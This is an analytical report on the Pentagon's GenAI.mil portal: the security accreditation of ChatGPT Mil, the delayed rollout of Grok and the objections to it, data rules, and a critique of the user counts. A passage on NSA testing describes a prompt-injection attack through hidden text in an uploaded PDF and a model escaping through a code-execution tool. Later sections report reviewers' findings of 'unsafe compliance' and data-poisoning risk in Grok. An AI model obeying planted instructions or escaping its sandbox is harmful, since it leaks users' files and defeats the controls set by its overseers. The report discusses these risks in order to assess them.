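A former defence official who had worked on such tests told Tucker that preparing a frontier model for the portal is "arduous". The department has not published a step-by-step record for ChatGPT Mil, but the official's description suggests roughly this process:

1. Engineers build an environment separate from the commercial ChatGPT and find enough computing power to run it.
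2. They set up a way to keep track of users and the security conditions that apply to each. For example, a contractor on one project may have no right to see another project's files.
3. They compile the data the model will use and try to anticipate what people will ask it to do.
4. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides much of the Pentagon's IT, prepares the environment and applies its own security requirements.
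5. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get into the environment and ways that the model could get out.
6. Once the system has passed, officials accredit it for CUI at IL5.

In the fifth step, the NSA might look for attacks such as instructions hidden in a PDF about truck maintenance. When a mechanic uploads the file, the model might follow the hidden text and copy material from the mechanic's other documents into its answer. The NSA might also look for ways the model could escape, such as using a tool for running code to reach a network that its designers had meant to close off.

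The last step can involve two decisions. DISA gives a commercial cloud service a provisional authorisation, and individual parts of the department can then authorise its use, according to *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*, a post by a Microsoft employee using the name wesand (2024). The department didn't name the office that made the final decision on ChatGPT Mil.

Some of this work should be easier for the next vendor because the department already knows who the portal's users are and what they tend to ask. But the NSA can't assume that one company's product is safe because another's was, so it would still have to check the new vendor's product, which seems to be the slowest part of the process.

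### Where it runs, and on which model

OpenAI wrote in February that the system would run in "authorized government cloud infrastructure". Neither the company nor the department appears to have named the cloud.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one possible host for ChatGPT Mil. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 25 June, shortly before the launch date Husain had given, that OpenAI's models had IL5 approval in GovCloud, AWS's cloud for government customers. OpenAI's government website lists only two products with IL5 approval, both on GovCloud, but ChatGPT Mil is not one of them. Microsoft is also a plausible host. Its Azure OpenAI service has had IL5 authorisation since 2024, and Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced newer OpenAI models for its government cloud in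 September.

Gemini presumably runs on Google's own cloud, so ChatGPT would probably keep working during a failure at Google with either host, but not during a failure of GenAI.mil itself.

OpenAI's models had IL5 approval on AWS GovCloud 67 days before anyone could open ChatGPT Mil. If AWS is the host, that gap shows how much work remains after a model has its security approval. A programmer can connect to an approved model, but the department still needed a finished product with accounts, file storage and a place on the portal.

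A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that ChatGPT Mil launched with "5.4 Terra" and would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra. "5.4 Terra" is probably a slip for GPT-5.4, since Terra seems to be a name from the 5.6 family. No later announcement appears to confirm the upgrade.

Other government customers already had the newer model. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 was available in the version of ChatGPT that civilian agencies use. That version is approved at the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the civilian government's security programme for cloud services. On 24 August, a week before the military launch, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) also announced Terra for GovCloud. By 9 September, OpenAI (2026) was offering GPT-6 Astra to the public.

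The person at OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Terra "our most advanced model", which was an overstatement. AWS describes Terra as the balanced choice in its family, with performance at the level of GPT-5.5 for half the cost, and Microsoft's list includes a third version called Sol. A mid-range model may well be sensible for travel forms, but a model that is a version or two behind is a weaker backup. The department will face this problem with every vendor as long as new models come out faster than it can approve them.

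### What users received

The product's core features are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Projects keep the files and conversations for a long piece of work in one place, so a planner returning to an exercise after three weeks does not have to upload everything again. Staff can use custom GPTs for repeated jobs such as responding to contracting opportunities.

The product also has "Offline Search", which gives detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information emerges. OpenAI's source did not explain how it works. The name suggests that it searches a stored collection instead of the live web. If so, it may suit work that must rely on known documents, as long as users remember that the collection could be out of date.

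OpenAI suggested modest uses for the product. In February it proposed summarising policy, reviewing contract documents and writing compliance checklists. In August one of its officials told Tucker that Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, might use it to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies, and that logistics staff might use it to reconcile supply records with maintenance records. Lopez reported that the department was offering free live and on-demand training on each of the portal's products.

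Custom GPTs may not last, because OpenAI is replacing them with plugins in its commercial products. Some business customers lost the ability to create new GPTs on 26 October, eight weeks after the military launch. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* exempts customers on its FedRAMP service from that cutoff but doesn't mention ChatGPT Mil. The department may have a similar exemption, but if it doesn't, offices that built custom GPTs in September might have to convert them within months.

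### What may go in, and where it goes

Staff may enter CUI into ChatGPT Mil but not classified information. At launch, Navy guidance still barred all personal data from the portal, Military Times reported. According to Semper Admin's guide for Marines, the November authorisation permits 36 categories of personal data. It appears to cover the whole portal, without separate rules for each vendor.

The new line is hard to follow. "Medical information" is a permitted category, but protected health information, which includes medical records and military health insurance claims, is still off limits. A clerk who wants help with a letter about a Marine's return to duty after surgery could reasonably wonder which rule applies. The guide advises people to enter only the personal data a task needs and to leave information out when in doubt. It also forbids using the portal on personal devices.

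OpenAI promised to keep data on the portal within the government environment and not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Pentagon security officials had worried early on about chatbots that store what people type and add it to their training data, according to Breaking Defense. For example, if a supply officer typed that a brigade was short of fuel trucks and that sentence entered the public ChatGPT's training data, the model might later include it in a reply to a stranger.

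OpenAI's promise about training on the data is narrower than some reports suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI would not use the data to train its models, which seems to mean all of them, but OpenAI's own wording would allow it to train a model solely for the government. There is no sign that it is doing so. Such a model might be very good at military paperwork, but it would also be hard to replace, because no other vendor would have trained a model on the same documents.

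The promise also doesn't cover everything users worry about. When GenAI.mil opened, several people told DefenseScoop they wanted to know who could see their questions. Keeping data inside a government environment stops OpenAI's other customers from getting it, but a sergeant may worry more about whether a commanding officer can read the chats.

### Is ChatGPT better for some jobs?

The defence official who briefed Tucker liked Gemini for search and for pulling material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". The official said people should be able to use the model they prefer for a certain task. Military Times shortened this personal preference to a statement that Gemini is useful for search and ChatGPT for text.

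Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that different AI systems excel at different tasks and that no single one would be enough for the department. In December 2025, a defence official told DefenseScoop that the models were "all good at different things". The official mainly cared about how much a model adds its own opinions and style to what it writes, which matters to anyone who has to produce memos in a fixed format. None of these people cited a test of the products on military work, though the department may have run such tests privately.

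The department's own best example of AI on a big writing job, however, suggests that Gemini is a good choice for text. In May the department told Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order (the long document that assigns every unit its tasks) for an exercise. Gemini was the only model on the portal at the time. Nine writers finished in six weeks, Military Times reported, where a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months. The comparison with normal practice comes from the department itself, and the corps might have done even better with ChatGPT.

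Some of the difference may come from the products' features rather than their underlying models. Gemini on the portal could search the web from the start, which is a reason to prefer it for search. ChatGPT Mil has Offline Search, and the department has promised more features over time. A preference based on a missing feature can disappear once an update adds it. New model versions could also change preferences, so an official's impression from August might not hold once GPT-5.6 arrives.

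Informal impressions are also less reliable than they seem. Suppose an officer gives both products the same ten tasks and picks the better answer each time, without knowing which product wrote it. Even if the products are equally good, one of them will win at least seven tasks by chance about a third of the time. The officer would then tell colleagues that the winner is better for staff work.

In a more useful test, experienced staff would grade answers to a few hundred real tasks of one kind, such as supply reports, without seeing the vendor's name. They would count factual errors separately from style. The department would need to repeat the test for other kinds of work and after major updates. This would take a lot of effort, but much less than approving a product for 3 million people.

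eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) pointed out that IL5 accreditation covers what information a system may handle, not which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. For now, users have to find that out for themselves. This is tolerable for travel forms, where mistakes soon come to light, but less so for a long policy summary that nobody else will check.

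### What the military may do with it

OpenAI wrote in February that its models on the portal would have safeguards "at the model and platform level" while "supporting all lawful uses". A safeguard in the model is usually training that leads it to decline certain requests. A platform safeguard is separate software, such as a filter that checks prompts or responses. OpenAI did not explain what happens when a safeguard blocks a lawful request, or name any use that the portal's terms forbid.

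In August, officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. The officials spoke on background, meaning that reporters could not name them. Their statement of intent does not bind the department, and a later official could drop it without changing the contract. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a great deal of computing power.

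The public can't check the contract because the final terms for the portal haven't been published. At launch, the department listed planning among the uses of ChatGPT Mil without specifying whether this included military operations. For *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, NOTUS asked about targeting, intelligence analysis and decisions to use force. A Pentagon official replied that the portal's tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, which didn't answer the question.

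OpenAI's terms for classified networks include limits, such as a ban on domestic surveillance, but NOTUS noted that the launch announcement did not state whether they cover ChatGPT Mil. One of the limits suggests that they don't, at least not in full. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. But GenAI.mil is open to the whole department, including the NSA. If the limit applied to the portal, an NSA employee who filled out a travel form with ChatGPT Mil would violate it. The portal could have an exception, or the NSA could have a separate agreement by now, but OpenAI probably wrote this limit with classified work in mind.

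The ban on classified data may do more to keep ChatGPT Mil out of combat than anyone's intentions do. Target lists and war plans are normally secret, so staff can't put them into the portal. Work that supports combat is harder to separate from other work. For example, a logistics officer might use only unclassified data to ask ChatGPT Mil to compare three routes for moving ammunition to a port. This would be lawful planning, but the ammunition might be on its way to a war. It is unclear whether the officials who spoke to Tucker would call this combat use.

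### User error and too much trust

Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, supports wider access to AI in the military. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people may enter information into a system that was never meant to hold it, and that "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean." An approved ChatGPT could make this mistake less common, because people who prefer ChatGPT now have a permitted version. Some staff were already using public chatbots for office work, and in June the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned about unauthorised "shadow AI" tools, NOTUS reported.

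The department advertises ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience". That familiarity could make it easier for a person who uses the public version at home and the military one at work to paste a document into the wrong window. It may also lead people to trust the military version as much as the public one, or more, because the Pentagon has approved it.

Withers warned of overconfidence in systems that can be "quite unreliable". The Marine Corps holds users accountable for anything they produce with the portal and requires them to verify the output first. Semper Admin's guide for Marines lists invented references, miscounts and misquotations among the errors to expect, and calls it a common mistake to treat the output as authoritative. Requiring this check is sensible, but it takes up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. A clerk who has to check every figure in a 30-page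 summary may be tempted to stop after the first few, particularly if those are right.

The errors can matter even in routine work. Service members asked DefenseScoop whether people should use AI to assess the risks of a rifle range or analyze the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if an uncaught mistake got someone hurt. Under the Marine Corps rule, the person who used the tool would be accountable, although they may have had little training in spotting its mistakes.

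A second model can help. If ChatGPT and Gemini give different answers about a regulation, the user knows to look it up. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model gets 10% of such questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from the same confusing passages, both will be wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. They might then give the same wrong answer, and a user who asked both would be more confident in it.

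## Grok for Government: delay, features and objections

Grok for Government opened on GenAI.mil on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, 36 weeks after the Pentagon and xAI agreed to add it. It had drawn more warnings than either of the other products. Most concern the public version of Grok, but some came from government staff who had reviewed the model for official use, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have explained how it dealt with them.

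### Eight months of "soon"

The department and xAI signed the agreement on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the portal opened. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave "early 2026" as the target for a first deployment. It also mentioned "newly IL5-certified capabilities", which could suggest that Grok had already passed its security tests. xAI was more careful in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), which described what staff could do with the product "when made generally available at IL5".

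In January, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that Grok "will go live later this month", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok did not go live that month, and at the end of February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, was still looking forward to deploying it "in the very near future", as quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). On 31 August, just before the launch, Tucker wrote that nobody had announced a formal deployment since the December agreement.

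Some outlets nevertheless reported that Grok was on the portal months before it was added. Particle.news' *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil as It Presses AI Firms* reported in February that GenAI.mil "now provides access" to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, when it had only Gemini. The mistake was easy to make because officials had already promised Grok several times. A small group may have tried Grok on the portal before August, but none of the official statements mentions a trial.

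Neither side seems to have explained the delay. Security testing is the most likely cause, as it was for ChatGPT. In his January speech, Hegseth had listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department would now treat as operational risks, and he had set up a team that could waive any requirement not set by law. If that team had waived most of the tests, Grok would probably have arrived sooner, so the delay is weak evidence that somebody carried them out. xAI may also have lacked some security paperwork. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) reports that in May xAI had only recently begun seeking civilian approval at FedRAMP's High level. By then it had held an agreement for use on classified systems for three months, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

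### From xAI to Starshield AI

SpaceX bought xAI in early February 2026. The deal put Musk's rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service, the social network X and Grok under one company, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*. SpaceX already used the Starshield brand for government satellite work. SpaceX's *Starshield* describes it as a version of Starlink for government customers that also offers earth observation and carries customers' equipment into orbit.

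The department used the name "Starshield AI" in August without explaining it. The name most likely means that SpaceX now sells xAI's model to the military under its government brand. The vendor's website now uses another name, "SpaceXSI for Government", presumably to match Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence".

The merger affects how much the Pentagon depends on SpaceX, which already sells it launches and satellite communications. In October 2026, Ukraine said that SpaceX had restricted its "military-grade" Starlink service and hampered its drone strikes and air defences, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026). This is Ukraine's account, and the Pentagon is a far more important customer. But if a dispute over Grok spread to satellite services, the Pentagon could not resolve it by switching to ChatGPT.

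### What users received

Grok for Government has three reasoning modes, called Auto, Fast and Expert. The department did not define them, but AI companies generally use names like Fast for quick answers, Expert for slower answers that take more computing, and Auto for a setting that lets the software choose. A contracting specialist buying generators might use Fast to look up an abbreviation and Expert to compare suppliers.

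The product also has customisable workspaces, persistent projects and playbooks. A project presumably keeps the files and chats for one job together, as it does in ChatGPT Mil. The specialist could use a playbook to save the steps of a good supplier search, such as which sources to check, what to ask each company and how the office likes its reports, so that a successor could repeat them. This is useful in the military, where people change posts every few years. The office also becomes more dependent on the playbook as the people who could do the job without it leave.

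The vendor advertises more than this to government customers in general, including help with code and editing of spreadsheets and presentations. Spreadsheet support would be an advantage, since Schaeffer found that Gemini on the portal could not produce a spreadsheet, but the August release does not mention it.

### The missing feed from X

In December, the Department of War promised users "real-time global insights from the X platform", which it expected to provide "a decisive information advantage". Its August release doesn't mention X or any other source of live information, and Lopez's article on the launch doesn't mention the X feature either. SpaceXSI advertises real-time search of the web, X and news on its government page, but the page doesn't mention GenAI.mil. There is therefore no public evidence that the feature exists on the portal, although the department hasn't announced that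 it dropped the idea.

There are good reasons to leave out live search. It sends search terms out of the protected system, and an analyst who looks up the same port ten times a day may reveal what the military is interested in. Anyone can post on X, including people who want to mislead the Pentagon. These risks don't rule out live search at IL5, since Gemini on the portal could search the web from the start. As far as is known, ChatGPT Mil has only "Offline Search".

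The omission may help the department avoid dependence on one vendor. Google and OpenAI can offer something like Grok's projects and reasoning modes, but they probably can't match what xAI called "unique access" to X. An office that built its morning news summary on posts from X would have been unable to move it to another vendor.

### The public chatbot's record

In July 2025, the public version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had removed the posts and added controls to block hate speech, according to Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI's Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*. Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* reported that the company also apologised, and launched Grok for Government days later. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI the same month. A group of Jewish Democrats in the House of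 Representatives then wrote to Hegseth about the danger of using "a compromised product subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025).

The next scandal came in late 2025 and early 2026, when people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs, mostly of women, into sexual ones. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million such images in a few days, tens of thousands of them showing children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation. Hegseth gave his speech at SpaceX days after the outcry, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station.

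The legal consequences were still unresolved when Grok reached the portal. SecureWorld (2026) lists a High Court claim by a British member of parliament and a criminal investigation in France. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reports that SpaceX told investors to expect hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs from cases involving xAI and Grok, including some over deepfakes. SpaceX is probably large enough to absorb these costs.

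### The contract and the data

Senator Warren questioned the contract in a letter to the Pentagon on 10 September 2025. Senator Warren's office (2025), in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who thought the award to xAI "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the award with Musk, who had recently worked for the government with access to sensitive contracting data, but she presented no evidence that they had. Federal records list the award as competed, but they don't show how xAI became a candidate.

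Warren also saw no sign that the contract limited how Musk could use what he learned about national security or about his competitors, and she argued that this could make it harder for the government to switch suppliers later. She did not explain how, but a vendor that learns from the military's own files could get better at military work than rivals who never see them. Her warning that Grok might create vendor lock came almost a year before the department promised that Grok would help eliminate it. Both could be right, because a third vendor makes it easier for the department to leave Google even if that vendor is difficult to replace.

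After the merger, six senators asked Hegseth in a letter dated 9 February whether X "or any third party" would have access to the military's prompts, outputs and logs, and how the department would deal with SpaceX possibly getting them (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). Such access could matter in ordinary work, because officials suggest using Grok for market research before a purchase, and the files for that research may contain the prices of SpaceX's competitors.

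The department's two releases on Grok and xAI's December announcement contain no promise like OpenAI's about what happens to users' data. The contract may well contain one, and an IL5 system should in any case be separate from the public service.

### Warnings from inside government

Most of what the public knows about the government's own doubts about Grok comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 27 February 2026. During the Biden administration, CDAO declined to use Grok. According to people familiar with the matter, officials found it hard to trace Grok's training data, considered its guardrails weak, and thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own product to find its faults). In November 2024, a classified NSA review found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude.

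More recent reviews reached similar conclusions. A GSA team reported that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" when it ran without extra safeguards, meaning it was too ready to do what people asked. People who had reviewed Grok for government use also told the newspaper that it was more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or biased material in the data behind a model. The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in mid-February, in part because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

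Most of these accounts are anonymous, and the NSA's review was 21 months old when Grok reached the portal, which is a long time for an AI model. The accounts still deserve more weight than the scandals over the public chatbot, because they come from people who were judging Grok for government use. If the NSA tested Grok for the portal, as it does other models, it could have checked whether its earlier concerns still applied.

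Others in government may have valued what GSA's reviewers considered a fault in Grok. Some officials found the model good at imitating an adversary in war games, a job poorly suited to a model that often refuses. xAI had also accepted all lawful uses, while the Pentagon was fighting with Anthropic over limits on Claude.

Demand for Grok was low that spring. Reuters found over 400 examples of AI use with a named vendor in federal records, of which three involved Grok and 234 involved OpenAI's models. The records exclude the Pentagon, but a source there told Reuters that many staff preferred competitors' tools. Michael's later remark about Grok's speed on Maven is evidence to the contrary. If staff avoid Grok, it is of little use as a substitute.

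### How xAI and the Pentagon replied

xAI has said little about the government version. It did not respond to The Wall Street Journal in February, to Reuters in May or to Vincent in August. On the images, Musk professed a commitment to preventing child exploitation and limited Grok's image tools to paying customers. According to Branch, who campaigns on AI accountability at the advocacy group Public Citizen, Musk and the company mostly blamed users.

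In the statement The Wall Street Journal quoted, Parnell called xAI a "national champion" but did not address the memos. GSA replied that it had followed its usual procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", which presumably refers to its list of approved products. The Pentagon does not seem to have published answers to any of the letters from Congress.

Hegseth came closest to a general answer in his January speech, when he redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully, and said it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". This would answer some complaints about Grok, but not the one about antisemitism. A model that casts doubt on the Holocaust, as Grok did in 2025, is not objectively truthful, so by Hegseth's own standard the department ought to test for such claims.

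### Which complaints apply to GenAI.mil

The portal version is probably not a fundamentally different model. Vincent describes it as a Grok model tailored for federal use, and SpaceXSI offers agencies "the same models" that power its other products, along with "direct, unfiltered answers". The differences are more likely to be in the standing instructions sent with every question, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the tools the model can use.

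| Complaint | What it was about | Likely to apply to the portal? |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts | The public chatbot | Possibly, if the cause was in the model and not in xAI's instructions to the public version |
| Sexualised images | The public image tools | Probably not, since the August release lists no image tools |
| Too ready to comply | The model without extra safeguards | Yes, unless the portal version has good safeguards |
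| Data poisoning | The model in government tests | Yes, and more so if the department adds live posts from X |
| Access to military data | The contract and the merger | Yes, but it depends on terms the public can't see |

In a second letter, dated 15 March 2026, Warren also cited a report that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results (Senator Warren's office, 2026). These conversations came from the public service, and a separate government environment should prevent a repeat.

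### What IL5 accreditation shows

IL5 accreditation shows that a system passed its security tests. It doesn't require testers to check how often the model's answers are right, whether it favours a point of view, or whether it will insult someone.

If a contracting officer asked Grok to compare four suppliers of satellite communications, including SpaceX, it could describe SpaceX's service a little too favorably, perhaps because its training data did, even if it had passed every security test. There is no evidence that Grok does this, but IL5 would not rule out such bias, whether in Grok or in Gemini when someone asks about cloud providers.

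Security and conduct partly overlap, because a model that complies too readily is also easier to trick with instructions hidden in a file. The NSA's testers would have reason to try such an attack, so accreditation is some evidence that the portal version resists it. Accreditation is much weaker evidence of what the model will write when nobody is attacking it.

Other federal rules do deal with conduct. Branch explains that the White House budget office requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards for AI uses it considers "high-impact". Most paperwork done on GenAI.mil probably doesn't qualify. In March, Warren asked whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, though her letter was about classified systems.

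If the department compares the three products on staff work, it could include the questions that led to Grok's offensive posts in July 2025. It would learn whether Grok is worse than the others or only has a worse reputation.

### The cost of a third vendor

Each vendor on the portal gives the department a substitute for the others, but also one more system to test, secure and oversee. If each vendor issues four major updates a year, for example, the department has 12 updates to review with three vendors, compared with four with a single vendor.

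Using several products makes a leak more likely, but it doesn't necessarily increase the share of material the department can expect to have exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that each product has a 2% chance each year of a leak that exposes everything its users have typed, and that the leaks are independent. With three products, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, compared with 2% for one product. But if users divide their work evenly among the three, each leak exposes only a third of the material, so the expected share exposed is still 2%.

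That share rises if people paste the same document into all three products to compare the answers, because each document then has a 5.9% chance of leaking. It also rises if the new vendor is less secure than the others. If the risk is 5% for Grok and 2% for each of the other two, and the work is evenly divided, the expected loss is 3%.

Adding Grok protects the department less than adding a second vendor did. Gemini and ChatGPT can already stand in for each other, so Grok matters mainly if both fail, if both refuse the same task, or if the department wants another bidder in a negotiation. The department offered Grok to its whole workforce on the first day. It could have had most of the benefit by letting a few offices use Grok regularly to learn its faults, while keeping it ready for everyone else.

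## What the figure of 1.7 million users measures

By the end of August 2026, 1.7 million different people had used GenAI.mil at least once. The count includes people who asked Gemini one question in December and never came back, as well as people who use the platform all day. Officials have also given weekly and daily figures, which are harder to believe. They have claimed that the platform saves a lot of time, but nobody outside the department seems to have checked this.

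### The published counts

Officials have announced the user counts one at a time and worded them differently. Stanley gave Congress one count in May in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) took another from a Pentagon post on LinkedIn. The claim of daily use comes from a speech by Michael, which DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes at length. The total had reached almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

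| Date | Wording | Who gave it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "just 80,000 AI users" | Michael, paraphrased, speaking in June 2026 | DefenseScoop |
| 2 February 2026 | "1.1 million unique users" | An unnamed Pentagon official | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | "more than 1.2 million discrete users" | Glassman, paraphrased | DefenseScoop |
| 14 May | "over 1.2 million users" | Stanley | Stanley |
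| 22 May | "1.3 million users" | Research and Engineering, on LinkedIn | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million people "using AI every day" | Michael | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO | CDAO |
| 2 July | "almost 1.7M users" | Headline | Kelley |
| 31 August | "over 1.7 million unique users" | Press release | Department of War |
| 22 September | 1.7 million "have used GenAI.mil" | Mazol | Harper |
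| 24 September | "more than 2 million users in one week" | Headline, citing a "top DOD official" | Graham |

The department doesn't appear to have published a newer count since.

The starting figure of 80,000 is doubtful. Michael dated it to December 2025, but Mazol gave the same number for the start of Trump's second term, 11 months earlier, and NIPRGPT alone had reached far more people by the time it closed. The 80,000 may also have been people who used AI regularly, in which case it isn't comparable with a count of everyone who has ever logged in. Many of the portal's first users also probably came from older tools, so growth from 80,000 to 1.7 million overstates what the portal achieved.

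Most of the growth came early. The portal had 1.1 million users within eight weeks of opening, when a pop-up and an email from Hegseth were urging everyone to log in. It took another five months to add almost 600,000. Officials then gave the same figure of 1.7 million in July, August and September. Growth may have leveled off because most people who wanted to try the portal already had, or officials may have kept quoting an old number.

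The department's August release put its workforce at "more than 3 million", so 1.7 million users would be slightly less than 57% of it. Michael mentioned a workforce of 3.5 million in June, which would make the share 49%. The user count presumably also includes people who have since left the department, so the share of current staff would be lower still. In February, OpenAI wrongly described the portal as "used by 3 million" people, which was the number with access.

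Even a very successful portal wouldn't reach everyone. Glassman told DefenseScoop that the department has a lot of mechanics and other people who don't spend the day at a computer. The share of desk workers who use the portal would be more informative, but officials haven't given it.

### Ever, weekly and daily

All ten people in an office might log in on launch day. By spring, four might use the portal at least once in a typical week, including two who use it every working day. The office would then have ten unique users, four weekly users and two daily users. The count of unique users can't fall, even if all ten people stop using the portal.

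Daily users matter most for vendor lock-in because they have built their work around Gemini. The six people who no longer use it might not notice if it disappeared.

Harper reported Mazol's estimate that about half a million people "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day". That is 29% of everyone who had used the portal and 17% of a workforce of 3 million. Mazol did not explain how the department identified these daily users, but the estimate is plausible for a tool that mostly helps with paperwork.

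Michael's figure of 1.5 million is three times as high and three months older. Eleven days after his speech, CDAO said just over 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once. If both figures were right, more than 90% of the people who had ever tried GenAI.mil were using it every day. Michael probably took the running total and added "every day" loosely. His phrase "using AI" could also include other tools, such as the Army's, but those are unlikely to account for a gap of a million people.

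DefenseScoop left "every day" out of its headline, but other coverage repeated the claim of daily use. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported "1.5 million daily users".

The September figure of more than 2 million users in one week is stranger, because two days before Graham's article appeared, Mazol had said that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. Weekly users can't outnumber all-time users, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

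The age of the 1.7 million total might not be enough to explain the difference. If 1.7 million people had used the portal by the end of August and half of them came back during the week in question, the other 1.15 million users that week would have to be newcomers who arrived within about three and a half weeks of the launch of ChatGPT and Grok. Extremely popular new products could attract that many people, but Mazol would surely have mentioned it.

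More likely, the running total passed 2 million that week, or the department counted visits instead of people. It might also have added up the users of each product, so that someone who tried all three was counted three times. It isn't clear which happened, so the figure is poor evidence of how many people use the portal in a normal week.

### What the prompts suggest

According to CDO Magazine, the portal had processed more than 57 million prompts (single requests from a user to the model) from 1.3 million users by May. GenAI.mil had been open for a little over 23 weeks by 22 May, so the average user had sent about 44 prompts, or roughly two a week. Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, or about five each.

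Two prompts a week is hard to reconcile with daily use. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day sends at least five prompts a week, and usually many more, because a task such as drafting a memo tends to take several rounds of corrections. If all 1.3 million users had sent one prompt every working day since the launch, the total would have been about 150 million.

That comparison is unfair to people who joined late. A clerk who first logged in during May had little time to send 44 prompts, so the average understates how often current users used the portal. But most users, 1.1 million of them, had joined by 2 February. If each of them had sent one prompt every working day from then until 22 May, the total would have been about 86 million. That is one and a half times the actual total, even without counting other users' prompts or any sent before February.

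The age of the data is a bigger weakness. The LinkedIn post also listed 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than the 1.1 million an official had reported in April, so some of its numbers may have been over a month old when CDO Magazine published them. If the Pentagon counted the prompts in early April, the average rises to about two and a half prompts a week. The 1.1 million early users could then have sent one prompt each per working day since 2 February, or about 50 million in total, but they could hardly have sent two each per day.

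Use may also have grown quickly before Michael's speech in June, and the total may leave out requests that other software sent through the API. Even so, only a very large increase would make 1.5 million daily users believable.

Use probably varies widely around the average. If half a million people had sent all 57 million prompts by 22 May, they would have averaged about 114 each, or roughly one per working day. Mazol's figure of half a million could easily be right for September, but it was probably too high for May.

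The number of prompts is also an imperfect measure of how useful the portal is. An officer who uploads a long regulation and asks one good question may save more time than a colleague who sends 20 quick ones.

Most users had little official training. Stanley told Congress in May that the department had trained more than 30,000 people on the portal, about 2.5% of the users he reported. A month later, Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and that there was a waiting list. Some people who tried the portal once might use it more if someone showed them how.

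### No count by model

All 1.7 million people in the August count had used the portal while Gemini was its only model, so the figure doesn't measure demand for Grok or ChatGPT. Readers could mistake it for a sign of demand for Grok because the Department of War included it in its release on Grok, right before describing what Grok would add.

Mazol estimated half a million daily users three weeks after the new models arrived, but his figure covers the whole portal. The department doesn't seem to have published a breakdown by model since then, so outsiders can't tell whether all three products are widely used, or whether one is and people have just tried the other two.

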